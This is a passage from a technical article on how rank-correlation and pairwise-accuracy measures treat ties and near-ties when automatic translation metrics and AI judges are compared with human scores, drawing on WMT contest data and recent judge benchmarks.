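Better translation systems will produce more ties of this kind. The 2026 contest has a separate subtask for such cases, in which entrants judge only whether a translation is free of errors and so can be published without further checks (WMT, 2026).

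### Equal quality or missing information

A tie can mean that two items are equally good, as when neither translation has an error. It can also mean that the evaluator couldn't tell which is better, perhaps because its scale is coarse or too few people voted, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two cases.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests AI judges on pairs of answers in which one answer carries citation marks, source titles or other signs of evidence. In some pairs the content is otherwise equivalent, so the judge should call a tie. In others, both answers reach the correct conclusion but one supports it more completely, so a tie misses a real difference. A judge's overall share of ties can't show how many of them are correct and how many miss a real difference.

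The two meanings call for different scoring:

| | The tie means equal quality | The tie means missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Tie in the reference | Count a matching tie as correct and any preference as an error | Leave the pair out |
| Tie only in the evaluator | Count it as an error, perhaps a smaller one than a reversal | Give half credit if the user will pick at random, or leave it out if a person will decide |

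Asking the evaluator in another way can sometimes show which meaning applies. Landesberg showed GPT-5 pairs of answers side by side and asked which was better, still allowing a tie. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had earlier given both answers the same mark although the reference preferred one. It now chose a winner in 97.9 per cent of them, and its accuracy was 78.5 per cent, ranging from 66.3 per cent where the reference scores were close to 94.1 per cent where they were far apart. Most of these ties therefore reflected missing information, much of which the judge could supply when asked differently.

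### The formulas

The measures below use the five counts introduced earlier: $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs, $T_R$ pairs tied only in the reference, $T_E$ pairs tied only in the evaluator, and $T_{RE}$ pairs tied in both. $N$ is the total number of pairs, $n$ the number of items, and $k$ the number of distinct scores in whichever ranking has fewer.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tau-a | $\dfrac{C-D}{N}$ |
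| Tau-b | $\dfrac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_R)(C+D+T_E)}}$ |
| Tau-c | $\dfrac{2(C-D)}{n^2(k-1)/k}$ |
| Gamma | $\dfrac{C-D}{C+D}$ |
| Somers' D | $\dfrac{C-D}{C+D+T_E}$ |
| acc_eq | $\dfrac{C+T_{RE}}{N}$ |

Tau-a is Kendall's original coefficient. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so if a reference ranking has ties, even an exact copy of it scores below 1.

Kendall introduced tau-b in 1945 to correct this. The first bracket counts the pairs that the evaluator doesn't tie, and the second counts those that the reference doesn't tie. An exact copy of the reference now scores 1. The formula leaves out pairs tied in both rankings, so the evaluator gets no direct credit for them. Tau-b is the usual choice in current work on AI judges. *GenRubric* (2026) uses it to compare automatically generated marking schemes with experts' schemes, and *LexRubric* (2026)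 reports it alongside rho and pairwise accuracy in a benchmark of legal tasks.

Stuart proposed tau-c in 1953. It adjusts for the number of distinct scores, which helps when one ranking has many more distinct scores than the other. It reaches 1 only if the items are spread evenly over the distinct scores.

Goodman and Kruskal proposed gamma in 1954. It uses only concordant and discordant pairs, so *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for checking medical data, describes it as "making no adjustment for ties".

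Somers' D, from 1962, treats the two rankings differently. The version in the table leaves out pairs that the reference ties but keeps pairs that only the evaluator ties. The evaluator's accuracy on the remaining pairs is $(1 + \text{Somers' D})/2$ if each of its ties counts as half right. This is also its average accuracy if its ties are broken by tossing a coin. The other version has $T_R$ in place of $T_E$. If both versions are positive, tau-b is their geometric mean.

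Deutsch and colleagues proposed acc_eq. For each pair, the evaluator can predict that the first item is better, that the second is better or that they tie, and acc_eq is the share of predictions that match the reference.

For Spearman's rho, tied items each get the average of the ranks they occupy. If four items tie for ranks 1 to 4, each gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. With ties, the shortcut formula that uses $6\sum d^2$ is only approximate.

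How much the evaluator's ties cost is easiest to see when the reference has none. If the evaluator ties a share $t$ of the pairs, then

$$\text{tau-b} = \text{gamma} \times \sqrt{1-t}, \qquad \text{Somers' D} = \text{tau-a} = \text{gamma} \times (1-t)$$

Suppose a judge gives the best of eight models a high mark and the other seven the same lower mark. Seven of the 28 pairs are concordant and the other 21 are tied, so the share of tied pairs, $t$, is 0.75. Gamma is 1, tau-b is 0.5, and Somers' D and tau-a are 0.25.

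### An example with six translations

Deutsch and colleagues use a small example to show how far the measures can disagree. A human reference and two evaluators score six translations:

| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluator one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator two | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Six translations form 15 pairs. The reference ties the first four translations, which makes six tied pairs, and gives the last two different, higher scores. Evaluator one reproduces the six ties and puts the last two translations above the first four, but swaps the last two, so $C = 8$, $D = 1$ and $T_{RE} = 6$. Evaluator two orders all nine untied pairs correctly but gives different scores to the four translations that the reference ties, so $C = 9$, $D = 0$ and $T_R = 6$.

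The table adds an evaluator that copies the reference exactly, which is useful for checking what a perfect score looks like.

| Measure | Exact copy | Evaluator one | Evaluator two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tau-c | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gamma | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Somers' D (with $T_E$) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Somers' D (with $T_R$) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
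| Rho | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| acc_eq | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

(Deutsch and colleagues give 0.29 and 0.38 for tau-c, because their formula leaves out the usual factor of 2. The order of the evaluators is the same.)

Gamma scores evaluator two higher than evaluator one and the same as the exact copy. Tau-a, tau-c and the first version of Somers' D also give evaluator two the same score as the exact copy. Tau-b gives the two evaluators nearly equal scores, 7/9 = 0.778 for evaluator one and 9/√(15 × 9) = 0.775 for evaluator two. Rho and acc_eq score evaluator one higher, by 0.07 and 0.33 respectively.

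Rho is higher for evaluator one because swapping two neighbouring translations puts each only one place out. Evaluator two spreads four translations that should all be at 2.5 over ranks 1 to 4, so two are half a place out and two are one and a half places out. The shortcut formula would give 0.94 and 0.86, slightly too high for both.

Deutsch and colleagues also suggest splitting acc_eq into separate scores for ties and for rankings, which shows the reason for the gap. Evaluator one finds all six of the reference's ties and gets eight of its nine rankings right. Evaluator two finds none of the ties and gets nine of its 15 rankings right. The other six rank one translation above another when the two are tied in the reference.

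Whether those six preferences are mistakes depends on what the zeros mean. If experts read the first four translations closely and found the same number of errors in each, evaluator two reports differences that don't exist, and acc_eq correctly counts them as mistakes. If the raters only had time to pick the best two translations and left the rest at zero, the order of the other four is unknown, and evaluator two may have it right. Gamma is then the better measure because it uses only the nine pairs whose order is known.

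### How the translation contest counted ties

WMT has changed its mind about ties several times. Up to 2020, its rules left out pairs that people had tied and differed only in how they treated pairs that the metric alone had tied. Deutsch and colleagues list the formulas, three of which turn out to be familiar measures:

| Contest years | Formula | A pair tied only by the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | $(C - D - T_E)/(C + D + T_E)$ | counts as a reversal |
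| 2013 | $(C - D)/(C + D)$, which is gamma | is left out |
| 2014–2016 | $(C - D)/(C + D + T_E)$, which is Somers' D | counts as half right |
| 2021–2022 | tau-b | lowers the result by less than under Somers' D |

Macháček and Bojar (2013), who organised the 2013 contest, explained their change in *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*. They argued that a metric should be penalised less for giving two translations equal scores than for strongly disagreeing with people. Gamma goes further than that argument requires, because it doesn't penalise ties. The 2014 rule fits the argument better, because it puts a tie halfway between a correct answer and a reversal.

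Under the earlier rule, which returned in 2017, a metric that gives two translations equal scores does better on average if the tie is broken at random. A tie counts as −1, while a random choice is equally likely to give +1 or −1 and so averages zero. Deutsch and colleagues tested this on the English–German data from 2022. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random raised its result from −0.459 to about 0.15, although the random choices contained no information about quality. COMET-22, which rarely ties, gained only about 0.005.

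The older rules left out human ties partly because people's scores were less reliable. Until 2020 the scores came mostly from crowdsourced raters, and for some years the organisers used only pairs with a large score difference, whose order they could trust. The expert error counts that replaced them are more reliable, and Deutsch and colleagues argue that a tie between two of them now probably reflects equal quality or a minor difference. This strengthened the case for giving credit for ties, which had previously reflected missing information more than equal quality.

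In their reanalysis, they ranked 17 metrics and an artificial one that ties every pair. They calculated each measure separately for each source segment and then averaged the results. The last column uses acc_eq after tie calibration, which treats small differences in a metric's scores as ties.

| Metric | Pairs it ties | Tau-b (place) | 2010 rule (place) | acc_eq, calibrated (place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
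| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | 0.209 (8) | −0.344 (14) | 0.545 (15) |
| Always a tie | 100% | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked first by tau-b, fifteenth by the 2010 rule and sixth by acc_eq. MaTESe's rank changed almost as much. Metric-X and COMET-22, which produce decimal scores and rarely tie, stayed in the top five throughout. Kocmi and Federmann had suspected that frequent ties were lowering GEMBA's segment-level correlations. They were right about the 2010 rule, but tau-b gave GEMBA its best rank.

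The last row of the table shows a weakness of acc_eq. The artificial metric is right whenever people tie, so it scores 0.534 without using the translations. The best real metric scores only seven percentage points higher. This baseline also varies between data sets. The 2025 contest again used acc_eq with tie calibration, and Lavie reports a baseline that uses only the source text. It must give every translation of a segment the same score, so its accuracy is the share of pairs that people tied. That share averaged 0.193 over the 14 language pairs with reference translations, where the best metric reached 0.558. A metric with an acc_eq of 0.55 would therefore have been mediocre on the English–German data from 2022 and close to the top in 2025. Anyone who reports acc_eq should also report the score for "always a tie".

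### Undefined groups and how to exploit them

Tau-b has a more serious problem when researchers calculate it for each question and then average the results. If an evaluator gives every answer to a question the same score, there are no concordant or discordant pairs, and tau-b is 0/0. Gamma, rho and Pearson's correlation are undefined for the same reason. Software typically returns "not a number", and the question drops out of the average.

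An evaluator can then raise its score by refusing to answer the questions it finds hard. Suppose it ranks four answers to each of three questions, and the reference has no ties:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b, every answer ranked | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| Tau-b, question 3 tied throughout | 1.00 | 0.67 | undefined | 0.83 |
| acc_eq, every answer ranked | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
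| acc_eq, question 3 tied throughout | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

If the evaluator gives all four answers to question 3 the same score, its average tau-b almost doubles. Its acc_eq falls, because acc_eq is always defined and counts these ties as errors when the answers differ.

Deutsch and colleagues showed that this works on real data. They took Metric-X, one of the two best metrics in the 2022 contest, divided its range of scores into buckets of equal width and replaced each score with its bucket number. Bucketing can only remove information, but with few buckets the metric's average tau-b rose by a large margin, while the number of segments in the average fell. The segments that dropped out were mostly hard ones, because translations with close scores landed in the same bucket, and a metric makes most of its errors on close scores.

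This can affect a ranking even when nobody is cheating. In the 2022 data, MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 from 773 segments and Metric-X had 0.270 from 1,133, because MaTESe had tied all the translations of many more segments. MaTESe was ahead only because its set of segments was easier. On the 773 segments where both had a value, Metric-X scored 0.296 and MaTESe still scored 0.281.

Counting an undefined group as zero lowers the average in the example above from 0.83 to 0.56, but it still rewards the evaluator for giving every answer the same score on a question where its correlation would have been negative. Deutsch and colleagues also object that a metric that ties all the translations of a segment would get zero even when people had tied them too. Comparing evaluators only on the groups where all of them have a defined correlation is fairer, but one evaluator that often gives equal scores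 can then remove many groups from the comparison. At a minimum, a study should report how many groups each average includes.

The set-up that causes this problem is still common. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a contest for AI evaluators, calculates accuracy, rho and a tau that accounts for ties for each question, then averages the results over questions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* does the same within each query. The risk is greatest when there are few answers per question and few score levels. With four answers per question, a judge that chooses among three marks at random will give all four the same mark about once in 27 questions, and a judge that gives most answers the same mark will do so far more often.

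Even when no group is undefined, an evaluator can inflate its gamma by expressing a preference only when it is nearly sure, because each tie removes one pair from the calculation. Deutsch and colleagues therefore warn against combining gamma with tie calibration, where the search for the best threshold could raise gamma just by turning reversed pairs into ties.

### When leaving out ties is right

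These problems come from using gamma to rank evaluators that can choose when to tie. Gamma suits other purposes well. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) considers gamma, tau-b, tau-c and Somers' D for comparing measures of an AI model's confidence, and recommends gamma where relative order matters most.

The clearest case is a reference that leaves some pairs unordered. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built one in *IF-RewardBench* to test how well AI judges rank answers to instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a required format. People checked each answer against each requirement. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. If each answer meets a requirement the other misses, the pair is left unordered, which doesn't mean the two answers are equally good. Reviewers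 then removed any remaining preferences they found ambiguous.

The average instruction in this benchmark has about seven answers and 11 preferences. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so nearly half the pairs have no preference, and a judge that ranks one of them makes no error. If an analyst entered these pairs as ties in the reference and calculated tau-b, a judge that got all 11 preferences right and ranked every answer would score only about √(11/21) = 0.72. Gamma and Somers' D with $T_E$ in the denominator would both be 1. Somers' D has the advantage that, unlike gamma, it would also penalize the judge for tying a pair with a known order.

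Wen and colleagues report tau-b for 22 judges and for people. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609 when it checked the requirements one by one, and people reached 0.755. The difference between these scores is informative, but how far either is from a perfect score depends on how the calculation treats the missing preferences. Wen and colleagues also use Somers' D to compare 15 judges' scores on a benchmark with how well the same judges pick the best of eight answers.

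Gamma is also useful if a person will decide the pairs that an evaluator ties. For example, one AI judge might have a gamma of 0.9 but decide only 30 per cent of pairs, while another has a gamma of 0.7 and decides all of them. If the reference has no ties, the first judge is right in 95 per cent of the pairs it decides and the second in 85 per cent. A team with enough human raters for the remaining 70 per cent might well prefer the first judge. A team without raters would have to guess those pairs at random, which would reduce the first judge's overall accuracy to 63.5 per cent. Gamma is the same for both teams, so a report should also give the share of pairs each judge decides. Fuzzy versions of gamma let a doubtful pair count in part, instead of fully or not at all.

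### Ties in recent studies of AI judges

Landesberg's study shows how much the treatment of ties can change a judge's apparent agreement with the reference. GPT-5's pairwise accuracy was 67.6 per cent when ties were left out and 55.2 per cent when each unresolved tie counted as half right. On a correlation scale, where 50 per cent is 0 and 100 per cent is 1, these are 0.35 and 0.10. The average tau-b within prompts was between the two, at 0.26.

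The lower figure is closer to what a user would experience. The judge in the study was meant to pick the best of four answers, but in 99 per cent of cases its top answer tied with at least one other, so the choice among the tied answers was random. The judge picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice among all four. It achieved 21 per cent of the quality improvement that a perfect judge would have made over random choice.

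Asking for direct comparisons cut the share of ties from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent on 7,000 pairs of answers. Accuracy with ties counted as half rose from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent, but accuracy on the pairs the judge decided rose only from 75.2 to 81.1 per cent, so leaving out ties would have hidden most of the gain. The results make both methods look somewhat better than they are, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to spot.

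In LongJudgeBench, different judges scored highest on accuracy and tau-b, and the results can be used to estimate roughly how much the penalty for a tie matters. Suppose that ties alone caused the discrepancy on the structure of scientific surveys, that the experts' rankings have no ties, and that all topics can be treated as one group. The reported accuracy and tau-b then imply that Qwen3-32B with a rubric ordered 60 per cent of pairs correctly, reversed 6 per cent and tied 34 per cent, which is enough to calculate the other measures. The comparison is Qwen3-Max with reference material, whose figures are consistent with almost no ties.

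| | Gamma | Tau-b | Somers' D | Strict accuracy, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with a rubric | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-Max with reference material | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last column, 2 × accuracy − 1, is the same as the translation contest's 2010 rule. Qwen3-32B scores higher than the other judge if ties carry little or no penalty, and lower if they count as half right or as errors. Missing verdicts could account for part of the difference, so the estimates are rough, but they show that neither judge is better under every reasonable treatment of ties.

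Many studies choose tau-b because it handles ties, without saying what the ties mean. *SteuerLLM* (2026), for example, uses tau-b to check an AI grader of answers about German tax law against human graders, and cites robustness to ties as one reason. Tau-b remains usable when there are ties, and an exact copy of the reference still scores 1. But it can give almost the same value to an evaluator that finds every tie and one that finds none, as in the example of the six translations.

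A measure of agreement on first place also needs a rule for ties. *GenRubric* counts a success only if every answer ranked first by the generated marking scheme is also first, or joint first, under the experts' scheme. If the experts' scheme has several joint winners, a generated scheme that ranks only one of them first therefore still counts as a success. Ranking all the answers joint first doesn't count unless the experts' scheme does the same.

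In some studies, ties hardly matter. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' rankings of homeless households by vulnerability with the official scores used in St. Louis. Many households had the same official score, so the researchers broke the ties at random ten times for each list. Spearman's rho between any two of the resulting rankings was above 0.98. Correlations between the AI and official rankings ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, so the choice of how to break ties could not have changed the conclusion that the two disagreed.

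This stability comes partly from the length of the lists (325 to 698 households) and partly from the choice of rho. If a long list has $L$ distinct scores, all equally common, two rankings made by breaking its ties at random will have an expected rho of about $1 - 1/L^2$ and an expected tau of about $1 - 1/L$.

| Equally common scores | Rho between two random orders | Tau between two random orders |
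|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Rho is higher because breaking a tie moves items only within their own block, and rho gives little weight to short moves. With eight possible scores, a researcher who checked only rho would conclude that the order was practically fixed, even though one pair in eight was ordered at random. With three possible scores, random tie-breaking adds considerable noise to both coefficients, so it is better to keep the ties and use a measure that has a rule for them.

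## Near-ties and the size of score differences

Suppose a metric scores two translations 0.801 and 0.800, and people prefer the second. Tau, gamma and acc_eq all count this as one wrong pair, just as they would if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1, even though the first mistake could easily be noise and the other is serious.

Machine translation researchers have proposed two remedies for comparing scores of single translations. Tie calibration treats small differences in a metric's scores as ties and uses only the order of the remaining pairs, but it tends to favour metrics with decimal scores. Pairwise Difference Pearson gives larger differences more weight, but a few very bad translations can dominate the result.

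### Tie calibration

Metrics with decimal scores almost never tie, so without calibration acc_eq counts nearly all the pairs that people tied against them. On the English–German data from 2022, Metric-X came only eleventh out of 18, with 0.325, while the artificial metric that ties every pair came fourth. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure that finds the most favourable threshold for each metric:

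1. For every pair of translations of the same segment, calculate the difference between the metric's two scores.
2. Sort these differences. Each one is a candidate threshold.
3. For each candidate, treat all pairs with a difference of that size or less as ties, and calculate acc_eq.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest acc_eq.

Calibration sets one threshold per metric for the whole data set. It moved Metric-X up to first place and the metric that ties every pair down to last.

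Suppose people give translations A, B, C and D of one segment the scores 0, 0, −1 and −5, where the negative numbers are penalties for errors. A metric gives the same translations 0.91, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.84.

| Threshold | Pair that becomes a tie | Correct pairs | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | C, D | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| **0.03** | A, B | 5 of 6 | **0.83** |
| 0.04 | B, D | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
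| 0.05 | B, C | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | A, D | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | A, C | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

The best threshold is 0.03, which ties A and B as people did. It also ties C and D, but this doesn't count as correct because people preferred C to D. Any higher threshold turns pairs that the metric had ordered correctly into ties.

Calibration changes only the metric's scores. Two human scores still count as a tie only if they are equal, so a single punctuation error can create a human preference that counts as much as any other.

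The resulting ties can also be inconsistent. If a metric gives three translations scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first two tie and the last two tie, but the first and third do not, which is impossible in a ranking. This doesn't affect acc_eq, which evaluates each pair separately, but it rules out converting the calibrated scores into ranks to calculate Spearman's rho. The threshold is also abrupt, unlike graded ties, because a pair just below it counts as a full tie and a pair just above it as a full preference.

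### Whether a threshold carries over to new data

A threshold would be more useful if it applied beyond the data used to find it. People could then treat, say, any difference below 0.05 on a given metric as unimportant. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with BLEURT-20, a metric with decimal scores. They applied the best threshold from the 2021 contest data to the 2022 data, and vice versa.

For English–German, the two thresholds differed by 0.03, and using the other year's threshold changed acc_eq by about 2 per cent of its value. For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not carry over between years. The best threshold for 2021 was close to zero, so predicting a tie almost never improved acc_eq. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because people gave equal scores to only 23 per cent of pairs in 2021, compared with 41 per cent in 2022.

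The best threshold depends on the metric, on how many ties the human scores contain, and on where in the score range those ties fall. On the 2022 Chinese–English data, calibration introduced ties for Metric-X mostly among translations with high scores, which suggests that most of these ties were predictions that both translations were free of errors. A threshold found this way may be a poor guide to how large a difference matters between two mediocre translations.

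Deutsch and colleagues argue that calibrating on the test data is still fair, because every metric gets its best threshold on the same data.

### Why calibration can favour decimal scores

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) disputes this. It argues that metrics with decimal scores can adapt to the number of human ties much better than metrics with only a few possible scores. The paper tests this with sentinel metrics, artificial metrics built to expose faults in a meta-evaluation.

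Perrella and colleagues made two of their sentinels by copying real metrics with few possible scores, MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM (which asks GPT-4 to mark the errors in a translation), and adding a tiny amount of random noise to every score. The noise broke all the ties at random but was too small to change the order of any two different scores. It added no information about quality, so a fair measure should rank the copies no higher than the originals.

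The researchers then removed tied or untied pairs from the 2023 Chinese–English data to vary the share of human ties from 0 to 68 per cent. When the share was low, the noisy copies did much better than the originals. With no human ties, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics tested, and GEMBA-MQM itself second to last.

Noise can help because breaking ties at random is sometimes more accurate than keeping them. Let $p$ be the share of the original metric's tied pairs that people also tied. Keeping the ties gets a share $p$ of these pairs right, while breaking them at random gets $(1-p)/2$ right, which is more whenever $p$ is below one third. Calibration can give the noisy copy the better of these results by setting the threshold at zero to break the ties or just above the noise level to keep them, but no threshold can break the original metric's ties.

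This objection is convincing when human ties are rare. It probably applies to the 2025 contest, where people tied about 19 per cent of pairs on average. It matters less for data like the 2022 English–German set, where they tied 53 per cent, because the noisy copies lost their advantage as human ties became more common. Perrella and colleagues warn that this does not make calibration fair when ties are common, since metrics designed to give decimal scores can adapt better than these crude copies.

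Finding the threshold on separate data doesn't fully solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the data for calibration and varied the share of human ties in it. The ranking of metrics changed with that share, and metrics with decimal scores did worse when the calibration data's share of ties was far from the test data's. The share also varies widely in real data. For English–German, it was 15 per cent in 2020, 45 in 2021, 53 in 2022 and 23 in 2023.

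They still prefer calibrating on separate data to calibrating on the test set, but say they have not found a fair option. They suggest studying what score differences mean for each metric and setting the thresholds in advance.

Calibrated acc_eq is still used. *PEAR* (2026) introduces a metric that predicts how much better one translation is than another, but evaluates it on single segments with calibrated acc_eq. The size of a predicted difference therefore affects the evaluation only by determining whether the difference falls below the threshold and counts as a tie.

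Others avoid the problem by comparing whole systems, whose average scores rarely tie. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, do so partly because of Perrella and colleagues' objection. One of their measures is soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it runs a significance test on the human scores and another on the metric's scores, and gives credit of

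$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|$$

where each $p$ is the test's p-value for one system being better than the other. A value near 0.5 means that the scores hardly separate the systems. If the two values are 0.52 and 0.48, the metric gets a credit of 0.96, although plain pairwise accuracy would probably count the pair as wrong.

### How grouping rewards the wrong skill

Perrella and colleagues trained three other sentinels on human scores from earlier contests. One receives only the source text, one only the reference translation and one only the translation being scored. The first two can't assess a translation they don't receive, and the third can assess its fluency but not whether it conveys the meaning of the source. All three should therefore rank low.

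Whether they do depends on how the analyst groups the translations. The table gives Pearson correlations on the 2023 Chinese–English data, with ranks in brackets. Metrics share a rank if their results do not differ significantly.

| Metric | All together | By segment | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) | 0.610 (1) |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.580 (3) | 0.201 (11) | 0.578 (2) |
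| Sentinel that sees only the source | 0.540 (4) | 0.000 (14) | 0.561 (3) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) | 0.378 (9) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) | 0.345 (12) |

With all translations pooled, the sentinel metric that uses only the source text ranks above COMET and GEMBA-MQM. Some source texts are harder to translate than others, so a metric can correlate with human scores by predicting difficulty. Long sentences, for instance, tend to have more translation errors. Grouping by system has the same weakness because it also compares translations of different sources. Grouping by segment removes this weakness, and the sentinel falls to last place because it gives every translation of a segment the same score.

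Some real metrics may rely on the same shortcut. With all translations pooled, XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with those of the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). Part of the agreement with the sentinel could come from the two metrics' similar design and training data. But XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of these as perfect or nearly so.

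Perrella and colleagues therefore recommend grouping by segment. However, this doesn't test whether a metric can tell a good translation of one segment from a bad translation of another. A publisher who wants to send every translation below a certain score to a human editor needs a metric that can do this. Each correlation also uses few translations, since a segment has only one from each system.

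### Pairwise Difference Pearson

The small number of translations per segment is a particular problem for Pearson's correlation. If all the translations of a segment are perfect except one with a trivial error, that translation's score becomes an extreme outlier within the segment, and the segment counts as much in the average as one with serious mistakes. Pooling the translations from all segments avoids this but brings back comparisons between translations of different sources.

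Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose a compromise called Pairwise Difference Pearson, or PDP. It takes the score differences between translations of the same segment, pools these differences over all segments, and calculates one Pearson correlation. Each pair enters in both directions, so the average difference is zero and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta x\,\Delta y}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta x)^2 \; \sum (\Delta y)^2}}$$

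where $\Delta x$ is the difference between the metric's scores for two translations of a segment, $\Delta y$ is the difference between their human scores, and the sums cover all such pairs in all segments. If every segment has the same number of translations, there is an easier way to get the same result: subtract each segment's average from its scores and then calculate an ordinary Pearson correlation over everything.

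Unlike tau and rho, PDP uses the score differences themselves, so a pair that people scored ten points apart can have far more influence than a pair they scored one point apart.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Each cell gives the human score followed by the metric's.

| | Translation A | Translation B | Translation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0 / 0.90 | −1 / 0.80 | −10 / 0.30 |
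| Segment 2 | 0 / 0.90 | 0 / 0.88 | −1 / 0.91 |

The metric gets the first segment right. In the second, it gives the highest score to the only translation with an error, but all the differences are small. Pearson's correlation is 1.00 for the first segment and −0.76 for the second, an average of 0.12. Calibrated acc_eq is 0.67. PDP is 0.99 because nearly all of the squared differences come from the first segment.

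A PDP of 0.99 seems fair if the minor error hardly matters, but it is misleading if the metric is used to pick the best translation of each segment, because the metric would choose the worst translation half the time.

### Results on the 2024 contest

Dilanni and Deutsch ranked 26 metrics, including Perrella and colleagues' sentinels, on the 2024 English–German data. The table shows the ranks of some of them.

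| Metric | Pearson by segment | Pearson, all together | Calibrated acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MetaMetrics | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| COMET-22 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| BLEURT-20 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

The sentinel metric whose only input is the translation ranks sixth under acc_eq and sixteenth under PDP. Its rank also falls on the Japanese–Chinese data, from twelfth to twenty-first, but rises on the English–Spanish data, from tenth to seventh. Dilanni and Deutsch consider the English–Spanish result less reliable because so many of the translations were perfect. All 26 metrics had an acc_eq between 0.680 and 0.689, so their ranks by acc_eq mean little. This narrow range doesn't explain, however, why PDP ranked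 a metric that doesn't use the source slightly ahead of COMET-22.

To find out why the two measures disagree, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each type of error in the English–German data. Each one copied the human marks for that type and ignored all other errors. They then checked which types did best under each measure:

| Spearman's rho between an error type's score and | acc_eq | PDP |
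|---|---|---|
| its total penalty in the human scores | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| the number of errors | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| the average penalty per error | 0.30 | 0.74 |

So acc_eq favours metrics that detect frequent errors, while PDP favours those that detect serious ones. People marked 1,884 punctuation errors, with an average penalty of only 0.14. The artificial metric that detected only these errors had an acc_eq of 0.526, level with the fourth-best real metric, but a PDP of 0.04. People also marked 39 outputs as not being translations, with a penalty of 25 each. The artificial metric that detected only these had a PDP of 0.459, higher than any real metric in the contest (XCOMET had 0.443). Its acc_eq was 0.431, barely above the 0.429 for a metric that ties every pair.

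Few people would choose a metric that checks only punctuation, or one that detects only complete failures, so neither result is sensible. The non-translation result is a serious weakness of PDP, because finding 39 obvious failures is much easier than judging thousands of ordinary translations.

### Repeated human annotations and added noise

Another way to test a measure is to include human scores among the metrics. The 2023 contest had two further rounds of human annotation. On the English–German data, these rounds ranked first and second under PDP, but fifth and eighth under acc_eq. On Chinese–English, they again ranked higher under PDP than under acc_eq, although XCOMET-Ensemble came first.

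Dilanni and Deutsch count this in favour of PDP because they assume people judge translations better than automatic metrics do. That assumption may not hold. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, found that the best metrics often rank level with or above human annotators, though the paper gives several reasons for caution. If some metrics are as good as people, a measure that always ranks people first is wrong.

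Dilanni and Deutsch also took the human scores as a perfect metric, added noise to them, and recorded how much each measure fell. They expressed the fall as a share of the distance between a perfect metric's score and that of random guesses. They compared PDP, calibrated acc_eq and Pearson's correlation both by segment and with everything pooled:

- Random noise in every score: PDP and pooled Pearson fell least.
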